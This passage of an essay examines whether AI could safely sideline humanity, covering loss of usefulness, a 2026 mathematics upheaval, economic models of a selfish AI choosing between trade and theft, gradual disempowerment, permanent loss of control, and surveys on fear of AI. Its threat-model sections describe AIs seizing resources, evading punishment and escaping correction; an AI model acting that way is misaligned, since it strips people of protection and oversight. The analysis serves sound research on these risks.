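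Deep redundancy extends to what people do in their free time. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could let microscopic robots keep her fit instead. Learning French takes years, but an implant might supply it overnight. A robot could soothe a baby at three in the morning without getting tired or short-tempered. Parents could still insist on doing it themselves, but if the robot did it better, the baby would get worse care for the sake of the parents' sense of purpose.

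Chace thinks a solved world is implausible, because every challenge humans have met so far has revealed several new ones. He may be right, but new problems would keep people useful only if people were better than AIs at solving some of them.

In Bostrom's view, people in such a world could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. Carrying the ball to the hole would be easier, but golfers choose a harder way because they want to play the game. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and a civilization could set itself far more elaborate obstacles than golf.

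An artificial purpose is easier to abandon than a real one. A golfer who gets bored at the ninth hole can go home, but the rescue leader couldn't leave halfway down the cliff, which may be part of why her work mattered to her. Bostrom's remaining purposes, which come from culture and relationships, are harder to abandon. If a man promised his dying mother he would tend her garden, a robot can't keep the promise for him. If a friend wants you to sing at his wedding, a better singer is no substitute. However capable machines became, people would still need one another in these cases because they want something from a particular person.

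It is less clear whether these purposes would be enough. One reviewer, whom Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, complains that Bostrom surveys the possible answers but runs out of time before choosing one. Bostrom also expects human nature to become fully malleable, so people who missed being useful could remove the wish. That would solve the problem if uselessness is bad only because it makes us unhappy. But a man who takes a pill to stop missing his friends still has no friends. Similarly, if contributing to other people's lives is part of a good life whether or not we miss it, people who removed the wish to be useful would still lack that part.

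### What we leave to the people after us

Much of what people do is for the benefit of others who don't exist yet. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but a disaster will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects many of their activities would no longer seem worthwhile. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* gives research, political reform, building, environmental protection and having children as examples. It also says Scheffler thinks art and even the pleasures of food and sex might lose some of their value.

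The disaster would also kill everyone's children and friends, which might explain the gloom. So Scheffler considers a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans become infertile. Nobody dies early, yet he expects people to lose heart in much the same way. We already know that everyone alive will die, and we carry on regardless. He infers that in some respects the existence of strangers who haven't been born matters more to us than our own survival.

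The thesis is more convincing about cancer research than about the pleasure of eating soup, which doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. Another objection, in an analysis published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, is that the thesis makes meaning resemble a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones. Each generation's meaning would depend on the next generation, and humanity will presumably end at some point. But most projects, such as building a bridge that people will use for a century, are worthwhile without an infinite future.

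In safe sidelining, humanity continues, which satisfies Scheffler's definition of the collective afterlife. Metapsychology's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes that definition as "the continued existence of other people after one's own death". But humanity's survival would hardly be enough for a cancer researcher. In the doomsday case, her work is pointless because there will be no patients. In safe sidelining there are patients, but the AI cures them whether she works or not. For her research to matter in the way she hoped, later people must exist and need it.

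Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Scheffler's view that traditions let us see ourselves as "custodians" of what we value. Someone who teaches a village's songs to its children needs them to grow up and care about the songs, but doesn't need them to run anything. A woman drafting a constitution needs more, because she is writing for people who will govern themselves. Scheffler's thesis therefore gives us reason to want humans to last, but whether they must also keep a central role depends on the project.

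Successionists could even use this argument themselves. In his essay "How to Grow Old", Bertrand Russell wrote that he would like to die while still at work, knowing that others would carry on what he could no longer do. If he cared only about the work, he could be content for an AI to carry it on, probably better than people would. But Scheffler also thinks that people want a personal connection to the future, so that the world after their death seems more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering of strangers. A future of AIs would presumably feel like that party only if we had come to know and like them.

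### Doing what a machine does better

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is less worried about losing usefulness. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he calls it "very likely a mistake" to think that a task is meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much.

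Amodei grants that people can still contribute today through comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at everything can be useful, because the better person has limited time. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him so that she can spend that time in court. This protection may not last, because if another copy of an AI could do the typing for a cent, nobody would pay the assistant more than a cent. But Amodei adds that people also greatly enjoy activities that produce no economic value. Manton (2024) quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* and offers a different reassurance, that there will always be tasks only humans are best suited for, though Amodei's point would hold even if there were no such tasks.

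Amodei's reply works well for gardening or learning the cello, where the person doing it gets most of the benefit, but less well where someone else's life depends on the result. If the rescue leader goes out in place of the drone so that she can feel useful, a walker spends three more hours in the cold. The more other people depend on a task, the stronger the reason to hand it over to a machine, so the work that now makes people most useful may be the first they ought to give up. He has shown that people could still achieve things and enjoy them, as the Culture's idle citizens do, but not that they could still make much difference to strangers.

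### Chess and Go

Chess players have already lived through part of this. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and within about ten years no human could expect to win a match against the best programs. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* says such matches are now pointless because the machine always wins.

But contests between humans have flourished. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, opened in 2007, announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022 and had about 200 million by 2025. Those figures overstate the number of players, since some people have several accounts and many have stopped using theirs. Much of the growth also came from cheap internet access, the pandemic and a popular television drama about a chess prodigy. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose interest in a skill once a machine has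 mastered it.

The board game Go provides a sadder case. Lee Sedol, one of its greatest players, lost four of five games to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in March 2016. When he retired in November 2019, he told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. But his explanation shows that Amodei's reply is weakest for someone like Lee, who had been the best at something and had organized his life around it. Most people have never been the best at anything and don't miss it.

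Professional Go players who kept playing improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players also began to depart from earlier recorded games more often, and their new moves tended to be better than new moves had been before.

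This counts against the fear that people will stop thinking once a machine thinks better, at least when they can study what the machine does. It doesn't show that players enjoyed the game more. Lee told the New York Times in 2024 that he had learned Go as an art, and that much of the awe people once felt at a player's originality had gone. Both can be true, because a move may be new to humans and still seem less personal if the player got the idea from a program.

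### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians went through something similar much faster. In July 2026, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at the field's main congress in Philadelphia. Many were optimistic. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, perhaps the field's highest honor, expected AI to handle technical details while people came up with theories. He thought people would change what they counted as a detail as AI improved. Jacob Tsimerman, another new medalist, thought AI would soon be far better than humans at everything professional mathematicians now do.

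Events over the next few months supported Tsimerman. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level test problems, and an unreleased OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model and claimed that they settled at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), only 127 came with proofs that a computer could check. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) puts the number closer to 300. OpenAI has since withdrawn some of the papers.

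Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, woke his daughter with his crying. In his view, OpenAI had "annihilated" the area he worked in. He had expected AI to solve a few of his open problems, but not all of them at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's nine-year-old son taunted his mother, Dana Moshkovitz, because "a robot" had solved the problem she had worked on her whole career. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces Aaronson's account, in which he concedes that the boy wasn't wrong.

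Some of this distress was about funding, jobs and how OpenAI handled the release. Young researchers had to rewrite grant proposals and job applications within days, and many mathematicians thought OpenAI had acted without proper warning. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", according to Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’*. But Duminil-Copin had a secure reputation and was in no obvious danger of losing his job, so his grief is better evidence that losing the work itself can hurt.

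Several mathematicians mourned losing the search more than the answer. Matt Zaremsky had spent four years working toward one conjecture. Daily Maverick reports that he compared this to slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton until a company dynamited the site and handed him the bones. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her favorite problem. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine, similarly says in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) that problems are interesting journeys and that AI models "just skip to the end".

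Mathematicians could ignore the published proofs and keep working, as people do crosswords with the answers printed at the back, but they would lose part of the appeal of research, which is that nobody knows the answer, or even whether there is one. Solving a crossword also brings little recognition. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks his colleagues are losing the chance to be heroes, the first to understand something and explain it to everyone else. *Maths et IA*, in the French magazine Revue21, sees some wounded pride in the reaction. But wanting to discover something for everyone is also a wish to be useful, and most of us would think less of a scientist who had never felt it.

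More hopeful mathematicians emphasized understanding. William Thurston had argued in 1994 that people want "personal understanding" more than knowledge. Early in his career, he proved theorems about structures called foliations so quickly, and explained them so poorly, that others left the subject and it died. AI could have the same effect on much larger areas of mathematics. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that 28 Fields medalists signed a letter in September warning that the "crucial human transmission chain" between mathematicians could break. This is close to Scheffler's concern about traditions, because mathematicians who want to hand the subject on need successors who can understand it.

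Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be unbelievably excited and would start asking questions at once. He may be right, because they would still have to understand each proof themselves even if they didn't have to find it, though Bostrom's implants might eventually supply that understanding too. But they would be learning, and would no longer contribute much to anyone who could ask the guides instead.

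Others think mathematicians are still useful because somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking. A colleague of Strogatz's compared the new models to a telescope, since people must choose where to point it. Arizona Daily Star's *Is AI going to kill math?* argues that people would want humans to explain a machine's reasoning before trusting it about an election or a medical treatment. These are good reasons to train mathematicians now, but they are less certain to hold in the long run. Tsimerman expects AI to get better at posing questions and explaining answers too, and he points out that people have already been wrong about what AI would never do.

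It is too soon to know how most mathematicians will feel. The most distressed are the most likely to publish a testimony or attract a reporter. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports both excitement and nostalgia for early 2026 at a meeting in London on October 29. On November 20, an Anthropic mathematician claimed that he and Claude had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* reports that the proof runs to roughly 250,000 pages, so nobody has been able to confirm it yet.

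### Who sets the rules

Games recovered partly because people could reserve them for humans. Chess federations ban computer help during tournaments, which makes sense because tournaments are meant to find out which person plays best. Research has no such purpose. If a theorem might improve body scanners, patients have no reason to care who proved it, and asking them to wait for a human would repeat the rescue leader's mistake. Mathematicians could hold contests without AI, as schools already do, and people would probably enjoy them. But this would turn part of research into a game, and the winners would show their skill without telling the world anything it couldn't already find out.

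The chess federations also had the authority to make and enforce that rule. Mathematicians had much less say over what happened to their subject. OpenAI decided what to attempt and when to publish, though it consulted an advisory group of nine before the October release. The mathematicians' anger may therefore be partly about a loss of control that chess players did not experience.

Even the mathematicians lost control of only part of their own field. They can still vote, bring lawsuits and persuade governments to regulate AI companies, and so could Lee. We can learn something from their experience about how people cope with losing rank, and how some cope with no longer being needed, but almost nothing about how a whole society would cope with losing control over its future.

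## Would sidelined humans be safe?

The mathematicians whose open problems disappeared in 2026 still had police protection, courts and a vote. In the safe sidelining example, humans have power only over local matters, and their safety is simply assumed. If people whom nobody needs tend to come to harm, those who fear being sidelined and those who fear being killed may be worried about earlier and later stages of the same future.

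We have some reasons to expect the arrangement to last. Space contains far more resources than Earth, so an AI would give up very little by sparing us. We might also protect ourselves through trade or property rights.

### A little sunlight

The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth catches only the light that falls on its disk. Earth's radius *R* is about 6.4 million meters, and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion meters. At that distance, the light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so Earth's share is

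π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 0.00000000045

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. More than two billion times as much sunlight misses us, which is presumably what Schmidhuber has in mind when he says that AIs will leave for the sunlight in space. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and hardly notice the loss.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered people who take comfort in how little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. He points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it; he would have to want to. Similarly, an AI with any use for more energy would do slightly better without leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth, unless it cared about something here. The collectors would still give off waste heat, but plants can't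 grow on infrared. The AI also couldn't start by using resources elsewhere, because the Sun, as *On eating the Sun* notes, contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

This argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building AIs until one does, because an AI content with a single solar panel would be less profitable than one that kept working on hard problems.

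One reader objected that we wouldn't be asking for a gift. We would be more like a woman whose company earned $77 a year until Arnault took it over and built his fortune on it, and who now asks to keep the $77 as a pension. Most people in Arnault's position would probably agree out of sympathy or obligation toward her, but we don't know whether an AI would feel anything similar.

A very small amount of concern for humans might be enough to keep them safe. If an AI captured all of the Sun's energy and devoted one millionth of it to human welfare, humans would have more than 2,000 times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. Because humans need such a small share, an AI would have to care about them only slightly, but this doesn't give it a reason to care at all.

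But an AI that cared about us only slightly might not give us what we want. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food would take more, but an AI that merely wanted humans to exist could keep them somewhere much smaller than a planet, or keep only a few. It might also have other slight interests, such as curiosity about how people behave under stress, that would be worse for us than indifference.

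### Trading with someone stronger

A lawyer can gain by employing a typist who types more slowly than she does because of comparative advantage, a principle that the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. An AI could gain from trading with humans in the same way. Suppose an AI can make 100 solar panels or 50 cables in a day, and a village can make 1 panel or 4 cables. The AI gives up 2 panels for each cable it makes, while the village gives up only a quarter of a panel.

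If one panel trades for one cable, the village can make 4 cables in a day and exchange them for 4 panels, 3 more than it could have made in that time. The AI gives up 4 panels, but it would have made 8 fewer panels if it had made the cables itself. Both are better off, although the AI is a hundred times better at making panels and more than twelve times better at making cables.

The calculation assumes that the village will still be there tomorrow. Suppose the AI could use the village's land and sunlight to make 10 more panels a day. It gains only 4 from trading. Even if the villagers gave it all their cables for nothing, it would save only 8, so no terms of trade would make their work worth more to it than their land. If the AI cared only about panels and could remove the villagers using few resources, it would do so. Yudkowsky observes that Europeans who reached the Americas could have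 traded peacefully with the people living there, but that those people's labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

Villagers who had to live on their wages could also starve without anyone robbing them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model in which an economy's output *Y* depends on its technology *A*, labor *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

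*Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from hiring one more worker. Suppose AIs can replace workers in every task, so building AIs adds to the labor supply, *L*. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by *n*⁻ᶜ. With *c* = 0.2, a thousandfold expansion cuts wages to about a quarter of their original level, and a hundred-thousandfold expansion cuts them to a tenth. Land becomes expensive because AIs can use it too, and a person's wages may no longer buy enough food to live on.

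Better technology could make up for this, and Epoch AI thinks it may do so for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The article's guess is that there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. These odds don't come from the model, and they concern wages alone, so people with land or shares might still live very well.

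Wages can fall without causing unemployment. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can hire humans or AIs. In one scenario, AI matches the average human in competence and ability to coordinate others. Everyone keeps their job, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. Firms will keep hiring humans even if AI outperforms them, as long as humans accept wages low enough to compete and are still better off working than not working.

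Horses couldn't meet that condition once engines were cheap. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals' work was no longer worth the price of their hay, so their owners, without any hostility toward them, bred fewer and sent many to slaughter. People still keep some horses, mostly for entertainment. But *On comparative advantage and AGI* says that no law of economics ensures there will be as many jobs as humans who want them.

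Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, vote on how to tax those machines, and use new tools to become more productive. The benefit from new tools may be temporary. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives a toy model in which people can stay fully employed at good wages if the technology that assists them improves fast enough compared with the technology that replaces them. If the assisting technology improves by 2% a year and the replacing technology by 10%, the ratio of replacing to assisting technology doubles about every nine years. Ownership could protect people for longer, if they can keep what they own.

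### Why a selfish AI might not steal

In the village example, the AI can take the land without risk. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) examines what might restrain an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it. If it steals the zinc, humans can do nothing, or they can spend resources to recover it and punish the AI, perhaps by cutting its electricity.

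Suppose that trading is worth 6 to the AI, getting away with theft is worth 10 and being punished costs it 5. It will trade if it is sure that humans will punish theft. If it thinks there is only a probability *q* of punishment, theft is worth an average of

10(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 10 − 15*q*

This is less than 6 only if *q* is above 4/15, or about 27%. A superintelligence might reasonably think its chance of getting caught was lower than that. Humans also have to be willing to carry out the threat, and they won't be if punishing a theft would leave them worse off than putting up with it. So an AI might be able to take everything in amounts too small to be worth fighting over.

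Thompson then supposes that humans can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory. An AI that robs them too heavily will drive them away and lose its future income. If there is only one AI and nowhere to go, it may still act like a settled ruler who takes part of each harvest and leaves the farmers enough to plant the next one. Humans can also refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI pays in advance, since it can't steal goods that nobody has made. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it cares little about the future.

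This makes a war of plunder less likely while we are useful. But apart from punishment, all these protections depend on humans producing something that the AI wants and can't get more cheaply elsewhere. The settled ruler spares the farmers because he wants their harvest. In safe sidelining, nobody needs what humans produce, and a patient ruler who wanted only the field would have as much reason to evict the farmers as an impatient one. Butler also made the machines' kindness depend on their need for humans.

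AIs might also respect human property because they need secure property among themselves and don't want to weaken the law. But the law can protect some people's property and not others'. In the nineteenth century, American settlers held reliable legal titles to land that their government had taken from Native Americans, and the taking didn't make the settlers' titles noticeably less secure.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

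Humans could lose their protection without an AI stealing anything. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even culture has had to keep people alive and able to work, because customs that starved everyone who followed them would soon have died out.

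If AI took over the work, these pressures would weaken even if nobody decided to harm anyone. A government that no longer needed healthy workers might keep its hospitals open for years out of habit or decency, then close some when money was short. The losses could also reinforce one another. People who lost their jobs would turn for help to a government funded by automated companies, and they would follow the debate through AI-written news. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political end of this process as an AI-run bureaucracy that works well but gives citizens no way to take part.

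Some evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers often listen less to citizens than rulers who depend on taxing wages. Many of these countries are autocracies. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969. This suggests that good institutions can survive after part of the need that helped create them is gone, though they would face a much harder test in a country where nobody's work matters than Norway's have faced with oil.

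People also look after many others whose work nobody needs, such as the very old and the severely disabled, which is evidence that being useful isn't the only protection. But they live among people who love them and who have votes and money. If all humans were in the same position, they would need someone else who cared about them and had the power to protect them.

### Would power leave human hands?

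*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but denies that all humans would lose power, because the people who still owned the companies and machines would receive the income instead of workers. If AIs earned wages too, competition from copies of themselves could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The notes add that fairly few people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If these people had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would presumably warn them that they were about to lose control, and they could agree to prevent it. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite technically successful alignment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

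That is a good objection to the claim that no human would be left in charge. But it is much less reassuring for people who own nothing, since their safety would depend on the generosity of a few owners. Humans have a long record of caring about other humans, which no AI has yet, but powerful people who didn't need their subjects have often treated them terribly.

It is also uncertain whether the owners could keep their position. Suppose AIs can own property, as Goldstein proposes in order to prevent war, and the world's total wealth grows by 30% a year. Human wealth grows by only 28%, because people spend some of it on themselves and sometimes slow their AIs down to check on them. After a century, human wealth is about 50 billion times greater, but humans' share of the total has fallen from 100% to (1.28/1.30)¹⁰⁰, or about 21%. These humans would be extremely rich, but AIs could outbid them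 for nearly anything scarce, including land. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition would not require AIs to own wealth, because a human owner could let an AI manage everything and still keep the profits. If that is right, the law on AI property could matter a great deal.

The notes add that handing decisions to AIs might be good for us, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Jedlička also expects a response, and complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens it but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He thinks merely expecting superintelligence could cause an abrupt upheaval, much as a rumor that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail.

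Some people will surely resist, but their success depends largely on when they act. Workers can strike effectively while their employers still need them, and customers can boycott a company while they still have money to spend, but these methods may no longer work by the time the harm is obvious to everyone. Governments have responded slowly even to climate change, which has been gradual and well documented. Resistance could also turn into violence among humans or between humans and AIs, so sidelining might lead to the conflict that other people fear.

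### When a loss of control is permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as permanently losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. This can happen "despite continued biological survival and material prosperity". Delegating decisions isn't enough to count as disempowerment. An airline passenger has no say in how the pilot lands, but individuals can refuse to fly, and passengers as a public can change the safety rules. The question is therefore whether people could still challenge an AI's decisions, change its objectives or replace it.

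Sienicki and Sienicki also separate how much influence people have now from the probability that they will lose it for good. People under temporary emergency rule may have little influence now but a low probability of losing it permanently. People who were sidelined but safe would count as permanently disempowered if they had no realistic way to take back control, however pleasant their lives were. Calling this an existential catastrophe would also require judging that it drastically curtails humanity's future potential, which depends partly on what one thinks that potential is.

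*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require control over AI itself. By this definition, if the townspeople in safe sidelining want good schools and get them, they have control over schooling, even though they have none over the stars. But to achieve goals reliably, people must be able to see what is happening, decide what to do and act with enough force to overcome any obstacles. The townspeople can do this only while the AI doesn't obstruct them.

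Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. For example, if thousands of automated systems managed the food supply and reacted to one another in ways nobody understood, shops might be empty even though no system was in charge. Keeping any single AI from taking power wouldn't prevent this.

Bales (2024) distinguished three ways AI could disempower humans. It could dominate them by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Safe sidelining is disenfranchisement without incapacitation, and possibly without domination. Anyone who expects it to last has to explain why people with no say in the future would keep getting what they need.

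### What would make sidelining safe

Humans could stop steering events, being needed and ranking first, and still be safe, as long as the AI cared about them and continued to care. The AI would have to give them some moral weight in its decisions, but it wouldn't have to give them more than anyone else, because supporting them would take so few resources.

Sidelined humans couldn't do much if the AI stopped caring about them. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its concern for humans fails, perhaps because it builds a successor with slightly different goals. The chance that its concern lasts a thousand years is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If humans could notice and correct nine out of ten such failures in time, the chance would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The starting figure is invented, but over a long enough period even a very trustworthy AI would be safer with someone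 able to correct it. Other AIs could do some of this correcting, if they didn't all fail in the same way. Humans would make mistakes too, and whoever could shut an AI down might use that power to rule everyone else.

Enforceable rights would also make sidelining safe, but it matters who enforces them. If humans can enforce the rights, they have kept some power over the AI, and with it part of their ability to steer. If only AIs can, the rights will last as long as AIs care about humans or find the law useful, and humans will depend on AIs as mountain gorillas depend on their rangers.

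Keeping some power protects people most directly, because it doesn't depend on what the AI wants. Humans would only need to control the land, energy and food that keep them alive, and be able to stop an AI from taking these resources. AIs could still decide what happened around every other star. This power would probably be hard to establish once a superintelligence existed, since the AI could get around most barriers humans could design. People would have to secure it earlier, while companies and governments still needed them.

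Someone who doesn't mind losing a central role, and only wants people to live long and comfortable lives, still has a good reason to want humans to keep some control on Earth. She could do without that control only if she were very confident in the goodwill of the AI and of every AI that came after it.

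## Which of the two do people fear?

A person can reasonably fear both losing humanity's central role and being killed, because sidelined humans would have good reason to worry about their safety. Experiments and polls can show which of the two fears people actually have. Social psychologists already had a distinction that seems to fit, though they had used it to study how groups of humans regard one another.

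### Two kinds of threat

A realistic threat endangers a group's safety, jobs or material resources. An identity threat, which some researchers call a symbolic threat, endangers what makes the group distinct. Suppose a large company opens a bakery in a town that is proud of its bread. The town's bakers face a realistic threat, because they may lose their customers. Their neighbors who don't bake may still feel an identity threat, because good bread set their town apart.

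Conflict with AI would be a realistic threat because it could kill people. Losing a job to a machine is also a realistic threat, but it has more to do with no longer being needed than with war. Identity threat is closest to losing rank, or at least to no longer being the only ones who can reason and talk. The loss of steering is harder to classify, because people in safe sidelining would lose it while staying safe and easy to tell apart from machines. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) list human autonomy among the things under symbolic threat, but most identity questionnaires cover only human uniqueness.

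Scores for realistic threat and identity threat therefore correspond only loosely to fears of conflict and sidelining. A woman who scores high on realistic threat may be worried about her job and have never thought about war. Even if she scores low on identity threat, she might object strongly to an AI governing her.

### Robots that outdo us

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured both threats in 311 Americans recruited online. Each participant watched a four-minute documentary-style video that included an interview with a robot. Some saw Geminoid HI-2, an android that has hair, skin and clothes and resembles the engineer who built it. Others saw NAO, which has a human shape but is easy to tell from a person. Some participants heard only that the new robots could lift weights, solve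 problems, and play tennis and chess. The rest heard that the robots could do these things better than humans.

Participants then said how far they agreed with ten statements about robots in general, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five concerned realistic threats, such as job losses and danger to human safety. The other five concerned identity threats, such as whether robots threaten "human uniqueness". The average scores were:

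| Robot in the video | What participants heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| NAO | Can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |
| NAO | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |

Among people who heard that robots outperform humans, those who saw the android scored 0.63 points higher on realistic threat and 0.91 points higher on identity threat than those who saw NAO. These are moderate differences, about 0.5 and 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The combination of a humanlike look and superior ability explained only about 2% of the variation in each score.

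Realistic threat scored higher than identity threat in every group, but this doesn't show that people care more about safety than about uniqueness, because it is easier to agree with a statement that robots cost people jobs than with one that they challenge the essence of being human. People who scored high on one threat also tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.65, so the experiment can't cleanly separate people with one fear from people with the other.

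More surprisingly, hearing that robots like NAO could outdo humans made no significant difference to either threat score. These participants seemed untroubled by losing rank unless the machine also looked like a person, whereas Turing thought that having any superior would humble us. A superintelligence in a data center would have no face, so it might disturb people less than a talented android. But it could talk like a person, which might have the same effect as a face.

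Participants who perceived a greater threat of either kind also tended to report less support for public funding of robotics research, but the correlation was stronger for realistic threat (−0.45) than for identity threat (−0.30). People may feel their uniqueness is at stake without seeing that as a reason to stop the research.

### Robots that don't take orders

An experiment about disobedience comes closer to the fear of losing control. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as able only to follow them. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots reported more of both threats, disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Statistically, both threats partly explained the dislike and the opposition,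 and realistic threat was often the more important of the two. But participants who disliked the idea of a robot that can refuse orders could have feared that it would attack someone, or merely that it would do what it thinks best.

Pauketat and colleagues tested a gentler kind of independence in larger samples, with four experiments on a total of 2,702 American adults. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterward. Participants read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room, gives up its calculations and spends a long time reading about wind and heat. In the other, it stays off until someone turns it on.

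The description raised Corion's perceived autonomy from about 12 to about 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief that AI is harmful rose by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation in perceived harm. Autonomy had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI in any of the three experiments that varied it. Perhaps people don't mind an AI taking up meteorology but would mind much more if it took control of the water supply. Pauketat and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of harm combined realistic and symbolic threats, so it can't show which of them rose.

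Describing Corion as able to feel had a less consistent effect on fear. It raised perceived harm in the one experiment that varied feeling alone, but not in the two later ones that varied feeling and autonomy together. It also made people more willing to treat AIs fairly. So people who believe an AI has feelings may start to care about its welfare without becoming more afraid of it.

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the two threats. It studied reactions to robots that looked and acted exactly like humans. In one experiment, telling participants that the robots had minds raised their concern about human distinctiveness by about one point. It didn't raise their concern about safety or jobs, and they were more comfortable with these robots than with mindless ones. People can evidently think that a machine blurs the line between humans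 and machines and still be happy for it to serve them at a hotel. The researchers hadn't registered this experiment in advance, and the statistical evidence was only moderately strong, so another team should repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

In another of their experiments, participants looked at a photograph of a person. Those told that it showed an advanced robot expected to be less comfortable interacting with it than those told that it showed a human. Both groups saw the same picture, so the robot's appearance can't explain the difference, and the robot hadn't threatened anyone. In interviews, many people said they preferred humans because being a living organism has value in itself, which is close to the loyalty that Williams defends.

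*Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (2026) also treats the two threats separately, in six studies of whether people would work with AI. Its evidence is of limited help because participants rated the threat to human uniqueness after saying whether they would collaborate. Those who refused may have rated that threat higher to give themselves a respectable reason for refusing.

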